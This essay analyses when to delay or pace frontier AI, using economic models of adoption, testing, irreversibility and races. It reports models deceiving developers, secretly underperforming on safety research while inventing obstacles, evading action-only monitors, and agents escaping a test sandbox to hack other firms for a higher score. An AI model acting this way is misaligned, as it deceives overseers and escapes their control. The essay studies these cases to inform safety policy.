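Acemoglu and Lensman use the same term for a rule that divides sectors instead of users. Sectors where the technology could do little damage may adopt it freely, and the others have to wait until a disaster looks unlikely. In their model, early adoption provides no information about the technology's risks, but they acknowledge that in reality it might. A trial in a low-risk sector would then produce both benefits and information, though it would reveal little about dangers that arise only in high-risk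 sectors, such as a failure in power grid control.

### Which harms show up in a laboratory

Gans argues that laboratory tests work when what is being tested behaves the same way outside the lab. This is roughly true of drugs, which companies must test before regulators will approve them. It is less true of harms that depend on how people respond. Generative AI may discourage students by making it harder for schools to assess their work, but over several years it may also give them new ways to learn. A test with one class for one term could detect the first effect and miss the second. Likewise, a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once everyone uses it.

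AI developers also worry about harms that come from what a system can do, such as breaking into computers, or from how it tends to behave, such as deceiving the people it works for. Testers can look for these abilities and tendencies before release. The better the tests, the more this supports waiting. In the two-period example, if the tests have more than about a 60% chance of exposing a real harm, a regulator does better by waiting and relying on them than by releasing the technology to 78% of people and relying on what its use reveals.

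Nobody has measured that chance for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Several events in 2026 give some idea of what tests and use can each reveal.

### A model that Anthropic held back for two months

On April 7, 2026, the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Instead, it gave the model to a group of organizations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, to help secure important software (Anthropic, 2026). It called this program Project Glasswing.

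Guerreiro and colleagues consider the program the kind of trial their model predicts, designed to produce information about risks before wider release. They add that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that companies would hold back a product for this reason.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, explains the delay differently. By the day of the announcement, the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. On this account, Anthropic had learned the most important fact before any outside release, and it delayed to give the software industry time to prepare by repairing its software.

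Willison's account fits the timing better, though a restricted release can serve both purposes. It also shows that waiting could make the same technology less harmful, whereas in both adoption models waiting helps only by revealing how harmful the technology is.

Whether two months is long enough for this depends on who moves faster. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives a formula for it. Let a be the yearly rate at which defenders put protection in place, s the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute for the withheld model, and τ the length of the delay in years. The chance that a defender's protection is ready before the delay ends and before attackers have a substitute is

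a/(a + s) × (1 − e^(−(a + s)τ))

If defenders need six months on average and attackers need a year, the formula in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives a two-month delay a 26% chance of success and a one-year delay a 63% chance. If attackers need only three months on average, even a one-year delay has a 33% chance. These times are invented, but they show why a longer delay cannot make up for slow defenders when a substitute is close.

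On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company had at first judged Mythos too dangerous to release. The public version came with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Anthropic also launched Claude Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In October the company set up three tiers of access for security professionals, with less automatic blocking.

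Anthropic therefore learned from testing that the model was dangerous in the wrong hands. Testing alone was less useful for predicting whether the safeguards would hold up against millions of users, some of them determined to get around them, or how much legitimate work the safeguards would block. Both depend on how people respond, so Gans's assumption fits them better.

### What OpenAI found inside the company

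In late September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

This is the clearest case of the year for learning before release. OpenAI found a serious fault without exposing the public to it, so public use is not the only way to learn about a model. But OpenAI had to build the model before it could test it, so a pause in development would not have produced the same knowledge. Learning in the lab therefore supports delaying the release of a finished AI model more strongly than it supports delaying development.

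Someone who wants a pause in development must also decide when people would learn the most from it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares a pause for safety research now with an equally long pause later, when stronger models could help with the research. Pausing later leaves people with less protection in the meantime. Under the paper's assumptions, waiting is worthwhile only if the stronger models make the research more productive and earlier findings would have become outdated. Nobody yet knows how productive safety research will be.

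OpenAI's experience with an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, was less reassuring. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), the company reported that the model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. After staff saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as capabilities research, and about 10% when it described the work as safety research. The company's automated monitors for such behavior mostly missed it.

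People noticed this by working with the model, which supports Gans's argument. But they were employees, so they could learn it without a public release. A company can learn a good deal by using a model for its own work, where it has skilled observers and can run a controlled comparison once someone becomes suspicious. Internal use still carries risk. If a company relies on a model for safety research and doesn't notice that the model does it badly, the company may believe its later systems are safer than they are.

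The case also weakens the assumption, shared by both adoption models, that a period without bad news is a good sign. When monitors miss most bad behavior, such a period may mean only that nobody has looked closely enough.

### How much a clean result is worth

If the chance of harm is p and a test exposes real harm with probability s, then after a clean result the chance of harm is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

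Starting from the 25% chance in the two-period example, this gives:

| Chance that the test exposes a real harm | Chance of harm after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 60% | 12% |
| 20% | 21% |

A regulator who doesn't know how good the test is can't tell whether a clean result should lower the estimated risk to 3% or barely change it. The evaluation group METR raised this kind of doubt in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

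METR agreed with the claim mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of their safeguards or training. That reason stops holding as models improve. Public use had not settled the question, although Fable 5 had been on general release since June. Ordinary customers rarely put a model in a position to cause a catastrophe, so weeks or months of ordinary use provide little evidence of what it would do in that position. For dangers of this kind, Gans's model overestimates how much can be learned from use, just as Acemoglu and Lensman's overestimates how much can be learned as time passes.

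The tests may also be falling behind the models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that these models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

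In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, λ is constant, so each quiet year is as informative about a coming disaster as the last. If oversight gets harder, a quiet year with newer AI systems should reassure people less. That counts against releasing systems in order to learn, because companies need much the same monitoring to learn from use as they need for oversight. It also counts against a delay during which nobody improves the tests. A delay that produced better monitoring would be worth more than it is in either model, because the company could also use that monitoring on later systems.

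A regulator could get a rough measure of s before deciding how long to wait. It could ask one team to train models with hidden faults and a second team, who don't know what the faults are, to find them. If the second team found nine out of ten, a clean result on a new model would be some evidence that the model is sound. The exercise would probably make the tests look better than they are, because planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise in training. But if the team found only two in ten, its clean results would be a poor reason to release anything irreversible, and another few months with the same tests would be unlikely to help.

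## Which choices can be undone, including the choice to hold back?

Option value and precaution both favor whichever course people can reverse. So far that has mostly meant waiting, but a technology usually becomes harder to change while people are finding out what it does. The British academic David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily change how a technology develops early on, when it doesn't know what harm the technology will do, but changing course is slow and expensive by the time the harm is plain.

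In *Collingridge's dilemma*, the steps that reveal a technology's effects also make it hard to remove. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that these effects become evident only as companies build the technology into products, deploy it widely and make it part of social and economic life.

Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, and advised governments to choose technologies that they could easily correct later. Some AI fits this advice well. A company that runs a model on its own computers can alter or withdraw it within days, even if millions of people use it. Developers can also find some faults before release, as OpenAI did with the model it shelved in September 2026. Collingridge's dilemma is worst for systems that nobody can recall and whose dangers don't show up in tests.

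### When both courses are hard to reverse

Collingridge's advice helps only if one course is clearly easier to correct, and in climate policy neither cutting emissions now nor waiting is. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions before the damage is certain. But a country might prefer to wait because it can't recover the money it spends on clean power plants if the damage turns out to be small. Kolstad (1996) analyzed the tension between these effects in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*.

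An invented example shows how the prospect of learning can favor either course. There is a 25% chance that emissions are harmful, and the government may or may not learn whether they are before the second period.

In the first version, the damage is permanent but the government can stop cutting at any time. Cutting emissions costs 4 per period, and emitting in even one period causes damage of 28 if emissions are harmful. In the second version, the damage is 40 but occurs only if emissions continue through both periods. Preventing it requires clean plants, which cost 8 now or 9 later and have no resale value.

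| | Cheapest plan without learning | Cheapest plan with learning |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent damage, reversible cuts | Emit: 7 (cutting costs 8) | Cut now: 5 (emitting costs 7) |
| Avoidable damage, irreversible spending | Build now: 8 (building later costs 9) | Wait, and build only if needed: 2.25 (building now costs 8) |

Many economists had assumed that climate policy was like the first row, so that expecting better information later was a reason to cut emissions more now. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails the standard conditions for that conclusion. This doesn't prove the opposite conclusion, though Times Higher Education reported that the two economists claimed it might even be beneficial to increase emissions.

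The regulator's two-period example also resembles the first row, because release was permanent but waiting could be reversed. The case for waiting would be weaker if delaying might mean losing the technology for good.

### What it would take to undo a choice about AI

| Choice | What undoing it would take | Grounds for thinking so |
|---|---|---|
| Run a model on the developer's own computers | The developer changes it or switches it off | Companies do this routinely |
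| Publish a model's weights | Everyone with a copy deletes it | Anyone can copy a file |
| Come to depend on AI | Organizations rebuild the skills and systems it replaced | Experience with older technologies; nobody has measured the cost for AI |
| Spread the knowledge of how to build a system | Probably nothing | People rarely forget a useful method |
| Let AI entrench a ruler or a set of values | Perhaps nothing | Conjecture |
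| Pause development | Governments lift the pause, but nobody gets the lost time back | Partly certain, partly conjecture |

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can publish a safer version later but can't make anyone switch to it. Keeping the weights private is easier to reverse, since the developer can publish them at any time. But the permanence of publishing also has benefits, such as letting a hospital keep its own copy of a model without worrying that the developer will withdraw it.

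Publishing a model's weights makes less difference the sooner someone else would publish an equally capable model. In late 2026 the best models with published weights are some months behind the best closed ones.

Publishing the best closed model would therefore give everyone its abilities only a few months early. Those months can matter, since Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models for only nine weeks. Each publisher may also be right that a similar model would have appeared soon anyway, but if all of them stopped publishing, the gap between closed and published models would grow.

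Dependence on AI is reversible at first but becomes harder to reverse. Collingridge argued that this happens with technologies because they come to rely on one another, so changing one means changing many. In the two-period example, releasing a technology and recalling it if it proved harmful was better than waiting, provided the recall cost less than about 11. If a recall would cost 2 today and the cost grew by half each year, it would pass 11 after a little over four years. A regulator relying on a recall would have to discover the harm before then.

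Knowledge is harder still to take back. If better methods keep cutting the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a legal limit on computing power would have to fall to a twenty-seventh of its original level within three years to block the same systems. Know-how also spreads between countries. In the scenario from Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a country six months behind the leader initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. That figure comes from a model fitted to assumed dates, and nobody has measured it.

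### Whether AI could make a state of affairs permanent

Apart from extinction, the most lasting change people fear from AI is the entrenchment of a particular ruler or set of values. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) defines a feature of the world as becoming locked in at a given time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. By this definition, a locked-in society can keep changing within a narrower range of possible futures.

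In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill recounts a scenario others have proposed, in which a dominant government writes a constitution and trains an artificial general intelligence to enforce it. The government gives the system control of the police and armed forces, by then mostly machines, and stores copies of it in many places so no accident can destroy them all. As the working copies learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that their goals are still the same. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

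Other mechanisms would remove the usual causes of political change:

- Rulers might never die, or might design the values of the generations that replace them.
- People might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their beliefs.
- A world government would have no foreign rivals. Even without one, borders might never move again if defense became much easier than attack.
- Once people had invented nearly everything they could, new technologies would no longer upset the existing order.

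A government could secure permanent power in stages. MacAskill imagines one that is secure for 10 years, uses that time to become secure for another 20, then for 40, and so on. If it had a 10% chance of losing power in each term, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten terms. But if the risk started at 10% and halved with each term, its chance of surviving forever would be about 81%.

No regime or ideology has lasted forever, which is the obvious objection to lock-in. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball still settles. The analogy shows that past change doesn't rule out future stability, but it isn't evidence that change is slowing. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and described his own main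 discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

The constitution argument also requires far more control over AI than anyone has now. If developers can't reliably tell what a model's goals are, a government could not be sure that its AI enforcer would keep to the constitution for a decade, let alone a million years. An AI system that escaped human control might entrench its own goals instead. We know computers can copy and store data accurately for a long time, but the rest of the argument is conjecture.

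MacAskill isn't confident that lock-in will happen, but guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be. Most of that reduction would come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. MacAskill also has a good reply to people who think an AI takeover would have lasting effects but all other effects will fade. They already believe it matters which civilization survives, so they need a reason to think it doesn't matter which human government prevails.

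The risk of lock-in can be a reason to slow development, but safety measures could also cause lock-in. MacAskill notes that governments might introduce widespread surveillance to guard against new dangers, which would also help them secure their power. Enforcing a worldwide ban on advanced AI could have the same effect.

### What holding back can lose

A government can lift a pause on AI development, but some losses during the pause are permanent. In Bostrom's timing model, people die while waiting for a technology that could have saved them. People will certainly die during any delay, but we can only guess how many of them advanced AI could save.

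A pause might also make later progress more abrupt. If companies keep adding chips while research on more capable models stops, they will have much more computing power when the research resumes. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) includes a model we can use to estimate this effect. It covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

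In the model, computing power doubles every six months. Research speed grows only with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. Each year of accumulated safety knowledge cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. Gan chose that rate so that a one-year pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40% if computing power stood still. The model's equations give the other figures in this table for a pause at the start of the period.

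| Length of pause | Time from restart to finish, if computing grows | Risk if computing stands still | Risk if computing grows | Risk if computing grows and the pause teaches nothing about safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | n/a | 75% | 75% |
| 1 year | 11 months | 40% | 52% | 87% |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 18% | 28% | 92% |

Unused computing power therefore cancels part of the benefit of a pause. It speeds up development afterward, which leaves researchers less time to learn about safety, so the pause is harmful only if they learn little while it lasts. The model may understate the danger of abrupt progress, because it assumes that training a more capable system quickly is no more dangerous than training it slowly. The 75% and 40% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has observed such a pause.

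Restrictions can also outlive the reasons for them. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk in front of every self-propelled vehicle on the road, and Parliament did not lift this requirement for light vehicles until 1896. Companies that already comply with a rule may lobby to keep it because it shuts out newcomers. A government can reduce this risk by having a restriction expire unless the legislature renews it, though this could also end a restriction that people still need.

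The risk of holding back that governments mention most often is that a rival may gain a lead. A lead is worth protecting only if it makes a country safer, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes that racing ahead without safety measures does so.

### When one developer's restraint changes the outcome

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out an influential early model of an AI race. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its system avoids disaster with probability s. For each team, winning safely is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams, and a disaster is worth 0.

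Suppose the teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

s ≤ Δ/e

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6. In this model, a leader can be careful if it is far ahead or if its rival would not much mind losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the second condition by proposing that developers promise in advance to share very large profits.

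Who suffers from an accident also matters. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers pay more and move more slowly, but only careless ones risk disaster, which gives them some reason to slow down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would hit everyone. Suppose a rival is about to launch a system that has a probability q of causing everyone a loss of D. A developer that launches an equally risky system first gets V − qD, and one that lets the rival go first gets L − qD. The difference is V − L, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice. Waiting has no option value here, because it doesn't prevent the irreversible harm.

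That conclusion depends on the rival launching whatever happens. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, so each country would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* shows that, for a wide range of assumptions about how much harm a catastrophe would do, each state's best response is to match its rival's choice to pause or race. There is also a range in which the leader pauses even though the country behind it keeps racing.

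Rivals can also respond to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment. The maximum speed is 1, and safety research advances at a speed g, which is less than 1. Disasters become possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the hazard λ, roughly the rate at which disasters would strike during an all-out race:

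- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between that and (1 − g)α, they may settle into either racing or a safe pace.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, endless racing is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

In one example, the two limits are 0.5 and 1, and λ is 0.9. Two firms that are level each get 0.40 from keeping pace with safety research and 0.345 from racing, relative to their current profits. But a leader with a small head start gets only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival always races. Slowing down benefits the leader if the rival catches up and then slows down too, so the leader must give up its lead without being certain of getting anything in return.

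Secrecy makes it harder for the firms to keep to a safe pace, because a firm that can hide its newest models for a while can build up a lead. The firms can then keep to that pace only if the delay before the rival notices is short or the danger is high. If the hazard is constant and the rest of the example is unchanged, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 lets the firms tolerate a delay about seven times as long.

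Gan estimates how much one laboratory could achieve by holding back alone. In the model's main scenario, three laboratories each put half of their computing into making AI more capable. If they all followed the rule that was best for them jointly, the period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. If only one adopted that pace, the other two would reduce their share of computing from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

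Each of the others has much to gain from speed, so they don't slow down more. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A racing laboratory needs a reduction of 8.3 points, because it counts only a third of the shared danger and delay would lower its chance of winning the commercial prize.

Gan also finds that the laboratories would slow to the common pace if they published every discovery immediately, since none could then get ahead. This finding doesn't clearly support publishing model weights, because it depends on every laboratory sharing everything without delay. A release that came months late or omitted the most valuable research would restore some of the reward for racing. Published discoveries would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan does not consider.

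All these results depend on assumed payoffs, and there is little direct evidence of how developers respond when a rival slows down. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a simplified race. Participants responded to what their opponents had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They had far less at stake than a company or government would. Still, the results give some support to the idea that rivals may answer restraint with restraint, and suggest that those who are behind will be the hardest to persuade to hold back.

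## Proposals to slow frontier AI development

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatures, some from senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Pacing* means deliberately moderating how fast companies develop more capable frontier models. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means for a slowdown, because the world may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

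The signatories' main concern was AI that does AI research. If each model helps to build a better one, progress could speed up until nobody can understand or control the results. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the letter says that some companies may be close to fully automating this research. The signatories added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

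A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training and that companies might have to pace development while society prepares, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports.

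### Four ways to pace American companies

The most ambitious proposal to slow AI development is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 plan from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. It would delay superintelligence until 2040 through an international agreement, and companies would make all their AI research public. Unused chips would pile up during a long slowdown and could power a very fast race if the agreement collapsed, so the plan also includes what the group calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

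An agreement like that takes time to negotiate, so in August AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* listed four rules that the US government could impose on its own companies.

| Rule | Example | What auditors would check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves customers | That none of it trains or improves models | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
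| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research | How each company uses its computing power | Most of the delay comes early, when it is worth least |
| Model lag | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Whether a model is helping with AI research | Exceptions for safety research would be easy to abuse |
| Risk cap | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The danger itself | Assessors would have to rely on judgment, under pressure from the companies |

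The AI Futures Project suggested starting with the simplest rule and working toward the risk cap, using only one of the two rules in between. Auditors often can't tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so under the minimum shares, companies would have to publish nearly everything they did with the safety share. A company that used it to improve its models would then pay the whole cost of work that also helped its competitors.

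The model lag slows development most when AI is rapidly speeding up AI research and has little effect otherwise, so people who doubt that such a speed-up will happen have less reason to oppose the lag.

A cap of 1% a month would still allow a large risk to build up over time. If three companies each ran that risk every month, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 40% in 17 months. The group points out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

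By November the group's members preferred other rules. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against a rule that would make companies stop only when auditors reject their evidence that a model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would probably approve such models under pressure. Thieves could also steal a company's methods before it deployed anything. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose that companies use at most 15% of their computing power to make models more capable. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of AI progress by a year, which they call "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover.

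Others in the group, elifland and romeo (2026), compared such a cap with a model lag in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* and found the cap about as good or slightly better. They say using both would be best, because the cap slows development at once and the lag has longer-term benefits.

### Amodei's case for pacing

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing frontier AI development. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the escape of OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults might take over the entire internet.

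Amodei also argues that slowing down is more useful now than it was in 2023, when thousands of people signed a call to pause AI. He thinks a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to show the faults that researchers needed to study. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He argues that if slowing down gave researchers another year or two for this work, it could greatly reduce the risk.

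Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. Companies in democracies would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, the democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent they could verify it. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

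The argument depends on how much safety research can achieve in a year or two. Amodei gives good reasons to think this research is more productive than it was in 2023, but does not estimate how much it would lower the risk.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a November paper by the economist Li Gan, examines what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research is. It covers the same stretch of development as Gan's racing model. That stretch takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which here means an irreversible loss of control over AI.

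Danger comes from two sources in the model. Operating a model is dangerous for as long as it continues, because the model has more chances to act against its developers. Advancing to a more capable model is also dangerous, because nobody knows how it will behave. The danger in any month is

(h + k × v) × e^(−S)

where h is the monthly danger of operating the current model, k is the danger of each unit of added capability, v is the speed at which capability rises, and S is the stock of safety knowledge.

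Slowing AI development increases the total danger if people learn nothing in the meantime. Suppose operating AI adds 0.01 to the total danger, H, each month, and the whole rise in capability adds 0.10, however long it takes. H is then 0.28 over 18 months and 0.46 over 36. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so taking twice as long raises it from 24% to 37%. Slowing down is useful only if people learn enough in the extra time to make up for this increase.

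The regulator makes two promises. The first, a *risk ceiling*, is that the monthly danger will never exceed 0.049 for three companies together, or about 1.6% for each. The second, a *development deadline*, is that AI will reach each level of capability at most 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The deadline reflects the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

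Gan measures the productivity of safety research against a *fitted* value, at which a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger. At that value, keeping both promises requires the following:

1. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows.
2. Safety research must therefore halve the danger about 5.8 times.
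3. Even if a company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. Compliance takes at least 17.2 months of research.
4. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months in total.

At the fitted productivity, the research takes 17.2 of the 30 months available. If research is less than 0.57 times that productive, it takes more than 30 months, and both promises cannot be kept under any policy. A shorter lead raises this minimum. If a rival could catch up in six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, only 24 months would be available, and the minimum would rise to 0.72.

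A company also needs computing power to develop the models. Gan proposes that the company first spend a year using all of it for safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow its original path of development with 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and use the rest for more safety research.

| Plan | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity | Loss of AI services over five years |
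|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety and 39% into customers | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |

The first plan leaves a risk of only 2% at the fitted productivity, but customers get no AI services for 30 months. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any policy works.

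These figures are based on judgment rather than measurement. The AI Futures Project supplied the assumptions of 18 months, 75%, a one-year lead and three companies, and offered its risk figures only as an example. The fitted productivity is the same as in Gan's racing model and is based on the group's judgment that a well-run risk cap could reduce the 75% to 40%.

Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the danger much lower, at 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk were 10% and everything else, including the ceiling, stayed the same, compliance would take a little over six months of research, and the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to 0.21.

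### What each approach would choose

A government that wants to keep its options open should begin with a pause, since it can lift a pause but can't undo a loss of control over AI. It should also make companies use the time for safety research. Under the AI Futures Project's simplest pause, all computing power would go to serving customers. According to Gan's formula, a year of this pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, or to 15% if the freed research capacity went to safety instead.

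The value of a pause also depends on when it starts. With the usual level of safety research, a pause that starts after about month 16 does more harm than good, because the existing models are already dangerous and little of the total danger is still to come. Some delay can still be right. If stronger models made safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learned early became outdated, the best time to start would be month 9. The case for a pause fails if researchers learn too little during it, or if a rival takes the lead in that time and keeps it permanently.

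**Robustness** supports a similar conclusion for a different reason. Gan tested the rules in ten versions of the model, with different assumptions about how safety research works, and adjusted each rule to delay development by up to a year. The table shows the change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points.

| Rule | Across the ten versions | If safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|
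| Early pause, with research capacity moved to safety | −68 to −21 | about −5 |
| Minimum shares | −71 to −15 | +5 |
| Model lag | −36 to +12 | +17 |
| Risk cap | −74 to +24 | The final model can never meet the cap |

The pause and the minimum shares reduce the risk in all ten versions, and the pause has the better worst case of the two. The risk cap is the best rule in some versions and the worst in others. When research is unproductive, the cap can leave a company operating dangerous models for years while it tries to make the next one safe enough.

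The pause helps slightly even when research achieves nothing, because the company has more computing power when it restarts and so spends less time at the most dangerous levels. This is the least reliable entry in the table, because it assumes that faster progress doesn't make each step more dangerous. In Gan's racing model, a pause in which researchers learned nothing raised the risk.

None of the ten versions includes a rival. If an unsafe foreign developer might take the lead during the delay, the pause could have the worst outcome, as Hold did in the regulator's table. A regulator who took that possibility seriously might prefer the minimum shares, which let development continue.

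The **precautionary** rules are hard to apply to these options. Maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes, cannot rank them because each leaves some chance of catastrophe. A risk of either 8% or 2% would be unacceptable in any other industry. Someone who takes extinction as the harm to prevent, and thinks a small probability of it justifies action, has to look beyond the four domestic rules. For them, the best choice is either an immediate pause that lasts until other countries join an agreement such as Plan A, or the outright prohibition that Scher and colleagues propose.

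That conclusion would change if the precaution created an equally large danger. A pause might do this by letting a careless government take the lead. Under Steel's consistency requirement, the regulator would then have to compare the evidence for each danger.

The usual disagreements over the discount rate hardly matter here, because both the danger and the benefits are close. At a rate of 7% a year, a catastrophe 30 months away still has 84% of its weight. In Gan's model, the growth of computing power alone doubles the yearly value of the benefits every year, so a few percentage points in the discount rate make little difference.

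Whether the 7.5-month plan is worth adopting depends on how far ahead a decision-maker looks. Suppose an official cares only about AI services over the next five years and expects that a catastrophe would end them. The plan reduces those services by 4.1% but, at the fitted productivity, removes about 94% of the cumulative danger, so it is worth adopting if the full-speed risk is above about 5%. But over two years the plan reduces services by 52%, so an official who looked no further would gain almost nothing from it even if the full-speed risk were 75%.

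Bostrom's method of counting only people now alive favors at least a short delay. If 1 person in 40 dies each year, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a safe outcome by about a fortieth of its current value, for example from 25% to 25.6%. If the chance is already 95%, the delay has to raise it to more than 97%.

### The case against pacing

Opponents argue that if American companies slow down, China will take the lead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. It adds that American companies cannot yet keep a determined government from stealing their work. If they race ahead, China might therefore soon have the same systems, while a slowdown would leave time to improve security.

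In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. This will matter more as AI does more of the research, since more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when American companies can't, but if three companies shared the American total equally, each would still have three times as much as China.

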